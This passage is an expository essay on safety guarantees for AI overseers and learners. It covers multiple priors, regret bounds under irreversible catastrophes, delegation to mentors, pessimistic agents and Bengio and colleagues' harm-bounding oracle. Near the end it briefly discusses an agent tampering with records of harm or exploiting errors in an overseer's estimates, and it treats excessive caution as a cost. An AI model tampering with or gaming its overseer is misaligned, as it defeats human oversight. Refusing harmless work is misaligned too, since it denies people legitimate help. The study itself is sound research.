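The cost of this approach is that the overseer has to refuse more. If the chance of a shutdown is *p*, a stockpile is worth *p* × $500,000 on average. Buying one is a good idea if it costs less than that, and selling one that the manufacturer already owns is a good idea if another firm offers more. With two priors, the overseer can buy only at prices that satisfy the lower one and sell only at prices that satisfy the higher one:

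| Chance of a shutdown under the two priors | Buys below | Sells above | Range of prices at which it refuses both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% and 10% | $50,000 | $50,000 | none |
| 10% and 20% | $50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 2% and 20% | $10,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| 2% and 90% | $10,000 | $450,000 | $440,000 |

A third prior between the two changes nothing, because the value of a stockpile rises steadily with *p*, so only the lowest and highest priors matter. Adding one outside them widens the range of prices at which the overseer refuses to trade. If the set includes priors of 0% and 100%, the overseer never pays anything for a stockpile and never sells one for less than $500,000.

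With the engineers' 2% and the manager's 20%, the overseer refuses to buy a stockpile for $60,000 and would also refuse to sell one at that price. The manufacturer therefore has a stockpile in the spring only if it already had one. The guarantee covers only the actions that the overseer approves, and refusing can also lose money. Refusing to buy costs an average of $40,000 by the manager's figure and $390,000 by the guesser's 90%.

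The overseer could instead calculate how far each option's expected result falls short of the best option's under each prior, then choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. With 2% and 90% in the set, buying the stockpile falls short by at most $50,000 and refusing it by up to $390,000, so the overseer buys. But this rule gives a guesser a reason to exaggerate. If the overseer adds the guesser's prior to its own 2%, it will buy whenever the guesser claims a chance above 22%, whether or not the guesser has evidence.

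Someone also has to choose the set, and the guarantee covers only the priors in it. If the set consists of 2% and 20%, the overseer would sell an existing stockpile for $110,000, because the sale has an expected gain under both priors. If the guesser's 90% is the right figure, the sale loses $340,000 on average.

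## When is a guarantee in expectation not enough?

A manufacturer that loses $340,000 on a stockpile can recover and learn from the loss. Mistakes that allow no recovery are the hardest test of Christiano's view, in *Towards formalizing universality*, that a guarantee in expectation is enough.

He thinks the worry about AI rests on reasons to expect harm, so a method that removes those reasons answers the worry. He adds that bad things may still happen, and that people should keep looking for more reasons they might.

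A series of decisions can carry a high chance of ruin even if each one looks good given everything the overseer knows. Suppose a proposal has a 99% chance of earning the manufacturer $1 million and a 1% chance of bankrupting it, at a cost of $50 million. The expected gain is $490,000, so an overseer that goes by expected value accepts. If it accepts up to 100 such proposals with independent risks, stopping only if the manufacturer goes bankrupt, the expected total gain is about $31 million, but the chance of bankruptcy is 63%.

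Christiano could reply that anyone who considered all 100 proposals together would expect a bankruptcy, so the reason to worry remains. The guarantee should cover the whole series, just as he wants it to cover the whole search for a plan.

This reply doesn't help if the overseer's probabilities are wrong. If the overseer puts the risk at 0.01% per proposal when the true risk is 1%, the first clear sign of the error will probably be the bankruptcy. An overseer that mixes a guesser's forecasts with its own can correct such an error after a few losses, but only if it survives them.

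### Why low regret is not enough

Ordinary regret bounds guarantee that the average regret per round approaches zero. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that this allows any number of mistakes, however serious. In their model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe (any irreparable harm) in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is the product of these payoffs.

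Suppose that a perfectly safe policy exists, so that a learner's regret is simply the risk it takes, and that it spreads this risk evenly over *T* rounds. A total regret of √*T*, which is roughly what Hedge guarantees, is disastrous here:

| | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total regret √*T*: risk per round | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of surviving every round | 0.003% | practically zero |
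| Total regret 1/√*T*: risk per round | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Chance of surviving every round | 90% | 99% |

Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The total can't fall during a run if no policy is safer than the comparison policy. But a learner that knows it faces 10,000 rounds can be more careful from the start than one that faces 100, and so can finish with a lower total.

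### Two untried actions

A learner that can only find things out by trying them cannot meet this standard. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions, *a* and *b*. In one environment, the learner earns 1 each round as long as it takes *a*, but if it ever takes *b*, it earns 0 forever. In another, *a* and *b* swap roles, and the learner has no way to know which environment it is in.

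If the learner starts with *a* with probability *q*, it falls into the trap at once with probability 1 − *q* in one environment and *q* in the other. The average of these two probabilities is 1/2, whatever *q* is. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner's expected loss is therefore about 500 or more in at least one environment. More computing power would not help. A guesser that picks *a* arbitrarily and happens to be right will have a perfect record from then on.

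Kosoy observes that algorithms designed for low regret in very general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. Many theorems avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that someone regularly resets the learner. Others measure regret only from wherever the learner has ended up. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a learner already in a trap counts as successful by this measure, since no action there is better than any other.

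A planner that has learned to predict well can also miss a trap if it relies on averages. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) considers planners that use only the average predicted result of each action. Suppose a task lasts at most 100 steps, a shortcut takes 20 and a safe detour takes 24. In one environment the shortcut is safe, so the detour wastes 4 steps. In the other, the shortcut has a 10% chance of leaving the planner stuck until the end, so it takes 28 steps on average, 4 more than the detour. The paper shows that the average predictions can be the same in both environments. The planner then makes the same choice in both and loses time in at least one.

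### Asking an advisor

Kosoy's solution is to let the learner hand a decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. The theorem assumes a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions. It also assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. The learner proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with *N* equally likely hypotheses about the environment and the advisor.
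2. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities, and follows the best plan for it.
3. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates the decision.
4. It updates the probabilities after each observation and discards any hypothesis that falls below a threshold *η*.

In the two-action example, one delegation is enough. The advisor takes *a*, which rules out the environment where *a* is the trap.

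If the learner plans about *H* rounds ahead, its total regret grows at most in proportion to *H*^(3/4), and the number of delegations at most in proportion to *H*^(1/4). Planning 100 million rounds ahead instead of 10,000 divides the bound on average regret by ten and multiplies the bound on delegations by ten. But going from 10 hypotheses to 1,000 multiplies both bounds by more than 1,000.

If early observations are misleading by chance, the learner may still discard the true hypothesis and then treat a fatal action as safe. By the argument behind Ville's inequality, the chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most *ηN*, which is 1% with ten hypotheses (*N*) and a threshold (*η*) of 0.1%.

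### Recognising the unfamiliar

Real agents rarely meet exactly the same situation twice, so Plaut, Zhu and Russell use similarity between situations instead of a list of hypotheses. They assume that copying what a mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. The difference in risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

Under this assumption alone, a learner that asks for help in a vanishing fraction of rounds is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the situations into many separate sections, and in each section one of two actions is slightly dangerous. The learner can't learn anything about the other sections from what the mentor does in one.

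Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 requests for help. At least 90% of the sections never get a request, so the learner has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in half of them. If each wrong action has an average risk of one in 40,000, the chance of surviving all 450,000 wrong actions is about one in 77,000.

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for an ordinary online learner to learn. The learner then uses a version of Hedge to predict what the mentor would do. It asks for help when it has never before asked in a close enough situation and seen the mentor take the predicted action. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and asking for help limits how dangerous each one can be, so the total added risk approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

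But the bound on added risk can shrink extremely slowly. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving it takes 8 times as many rounds if one number describes each situation, and about 2 million times as many if ten numbers do.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards. Their learner's average reward approaches the mentor's even with infinitely many possible situations and no resets, while it queries the mentor less and less often. They compare the learner with a mentor who starts in the same place and then acts independently, so if the learner falls into a trap, all the reward it misses afterwards counts against it.

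The guarantee only measures the learner against its mentor. If the mentor would build a warehouse on a flood plain, a learner that does the same has no regret, even though a guesser that avoids the river for a bad reason will do better.

Without a mentor, the learner's only protection may be to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain in any round. An agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every input is far from anything familiar, there is no safe way to explore, so low regret is impossible. Otherwise, if the inputs are independent draws from the same source, an agent that is cautious about unfamiliar inputs can make its average regret approach zero. This bound becomes weak when describing an input takes many numbers.

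### Assuming the worst

A pessimistic agent can avoid dangers that nobody has described to it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a prior over a set of world-models, which can be as broad as the set of hypotheses in Solomonoff induction. The agent takes the most probable models until they cover a share *β* of the total probability. It rates each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of these models and prefers the highest-rated plan. It defers to a mentor if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

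If an event has never happened, such as a chemical explosion at one of the manufacturer's plants, the chance that the agent will ever be the first to cause it is at most (1 − *β*)/(*cw*). *w* is the prior weight of the true world-model, and *c* is the weight of a certain false model divided by *w*. The false model matches the truth until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever.

Since both models make the same predictions until then, no evidence can separate them, and their relative weight stays at *c*. If *β* is high enough, the agent keeps considering the false model, and any plan that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The same kind of imaginary threat keeps AIXI on a bad plan in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, but here it keeps the agent away from unknown dangers.

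The designers don't have to define the event or even be able to recognise it, although a program must be able to detect it within certain time and memory limits. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If *w* is 1% and *c* is 0.1%, limiting the risk to 5% requires a *β* of 99.99995%. Letting the mentor act alone at first can increase the weight of the true model, so that a lower *β* is enough.

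The mentor doesn't need to be good at judging plans. Cohen and Hutter note that mentors may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves. A buyer who could never find a backdoor in a new computer design can still be a safe mentor by choosing an ordinary computer.

The agent is just as wary of unprecedented successes. If the manufacturer has never bought parts from abroad, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to try, and a guesser who tries it and succeeds will do better. But the agent can improve on its mentor where there are precedents. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward ½. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

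These results require the true environment to be among the agent's models. The agent's performance approaches the mentor's only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. The calculations are also impractical unless the set of models is very simple.

### A bound on the chance of harm

An overseer that only approves or rejects another agent's actions can also assume the worst. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. The committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct one, so an action is safe enough if that highest estimate is acceptable.

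Real theories are not equally plausible. Suppose an agent proposes storing chemicals in a riverside warehouse, and the overseer rejects anything with more than a 5% chance of harm:

| Theory | Current probability | Chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Floods almost never reach the warehouse | 90% | 0.1% |
| Floods reach it occasionally | 9% | 1% |
| Floods reach it in most years | 1% | 60% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 0.78%, so an overseer that went by the average would approve. Bengio and colleagues instead look for a theory that is both cautious and plausible. They offer two ways to find one, depending on how the data arise.

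If the data are independent draws from a fixed source, the overseer can multiply each theory's probability by its chance of harm and use the theory with the largest product. Here that is the last theory, so the overseer refuses. With enough data, the true theory will become the most probable. From then on, any theory with a larger product than the true one must also have a higher chance of harm, so the overseer can't underestimate the danger. However, the overseer can't tell from this result when it has enough data.

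Without that assumption about the data, the overseer can rank the theories by probability and keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction *α* of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. It then takes the highest chance of harm under any of the kept theories as its estimate. If *α* is less than *δ* times the true theory's prior probability, then with a probability of at least 1 − *δ* the true theory stays in the set forever. While the true theory is in the set, the overseer doesn't underestimate the chance of harm.

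For example, if the true theory has a prior of 10% and *δ* is 5%, *α* must be below 0.5%. The overseer then keeps the theory about frequent floods and refuses. With an *α* of 5%, it would drop that theory and approve.

The proof uses Ville's inequality again. It divides the probability that the overseer's whole mixture gave to the data by the probability that the true theory gave to them. When the data come from the true theory, this ratio averages at most 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/*δ* is at most *δ*. The true theory's current probability is its prior divided by this ratio, so the chance that it ever falls below *δ* times its prior is also at most *δ*.

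The argument fails if the true theory has a prior of zero. Suppose harm follows whenever a fair coin lands heads, but the overseer considers only two theories, which put the chance of heads at 40% and 60%. Its confidence never settles on either one. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which is enough to give one theory odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1. Whenever the 40% theory is that far ahead, the overseer puts the risk of harm at no more than 40%, though the true risk is 50%.

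A false theory can also get lucky. In another of the paper's examples, two theories disagree only about the first observation. Suppose they start with equal weight, and the true theory gives one result a 5% chance while the false theory gives it 100%. If that result occurs, the true theory's weight falls from 50% to 4.8% and stays there, because the theories agree about every later observation. The false theory acts as a bold guesser inside the overseer's mixture. With *δ* at 5%, *α* must be below 2.5%, so the overseer would still keep the true theory in its set.

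A small *α* also helps if the agent could tamper with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, the theories "harm happened" and "someone recorded harm" fit the data equally well. If the overseer keeps both theories and tampering counts as harmful under the true one, the overseer can refuse the first attempt. Once tampering succeeds, the wrong theory will tend to fit the data better.

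### What the bound costs

Bengio and colleagues tested their method on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm's average reward depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits, and all 1,024 possible strings were equally likely. The machine exploded if a reward was too high, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. The agent could play for up to 25 rounds.

The overseer rejected almost every action when *α* was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. With *α* close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. Values in between gave results similar to averaging over the theories. Since each string started with a probability of 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees 95% reliability only if *α* is below about 0.005%, which makes the overseer very cautious.

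The number of explosions also depends on the risk limit. Even an overseer that knew the true string allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10% risk. If each of 25 actions has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help, as in Cohen and Hutter's work. They also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the overseer's estimates, since a real overseer could only approximate these calculations.

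### An honest predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world. It would use Bayesian caution, keeping several plausible theories under consideration to avoid overconfidence in any one of them.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a safety argument for the predictor in such a system. Before releasing an answer, the system compares the predicted log-odds of harm if it answers with the log-odds if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. For example, increasing the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% raises the log-odds by 2.3.

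The paper's theorem puts an upper limit on the risk that training will produce a predictor that repeatedly understates harm in a coordinated way. At each level of training error, some share of the possible predictors is dangerous. The chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most the largest such share, multiplied by a limit on how much training could increase it. If the share is at most one in a million and training could multiply it by at most 100, the chance is at most one in 10,000. The paper does not measure either number. It argues that the share should be small because this kind of harm takes many coordinated errors, which a randomly initialised predictor would hardly ever make, and that training should not increase the share much because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers.

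This guarantee is relative to the probabilities that the data and prior support, and it does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It therefore leaves the same gap as Christiano's argument. If nothing in the data or prior pointed to the flood risk, an honest predictor could approve the riverside warehouse without violating the theorem.

### Losing to the survivors

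A more cautious overseer could refuse the warehouse, but it would also refuse some bold proposals that would have succeeded. Suppose 100 guessers each run a separate firm and accept ten proposals in a row. Each proposal has a 95% chance of earning $1 million and a 5% chance of ruining the firm. An overseer that refuses every proposal earns nothing.

About 60 of the guessers will get through all ten proposals and finish $10 million ahead of the overseer. The other 40 or so will be out of business, so a comparison of surviving firms will include only the successes. But a manufacturer that hires one of the survivors to make ten more such decisions still has a 40% chance of ruin.
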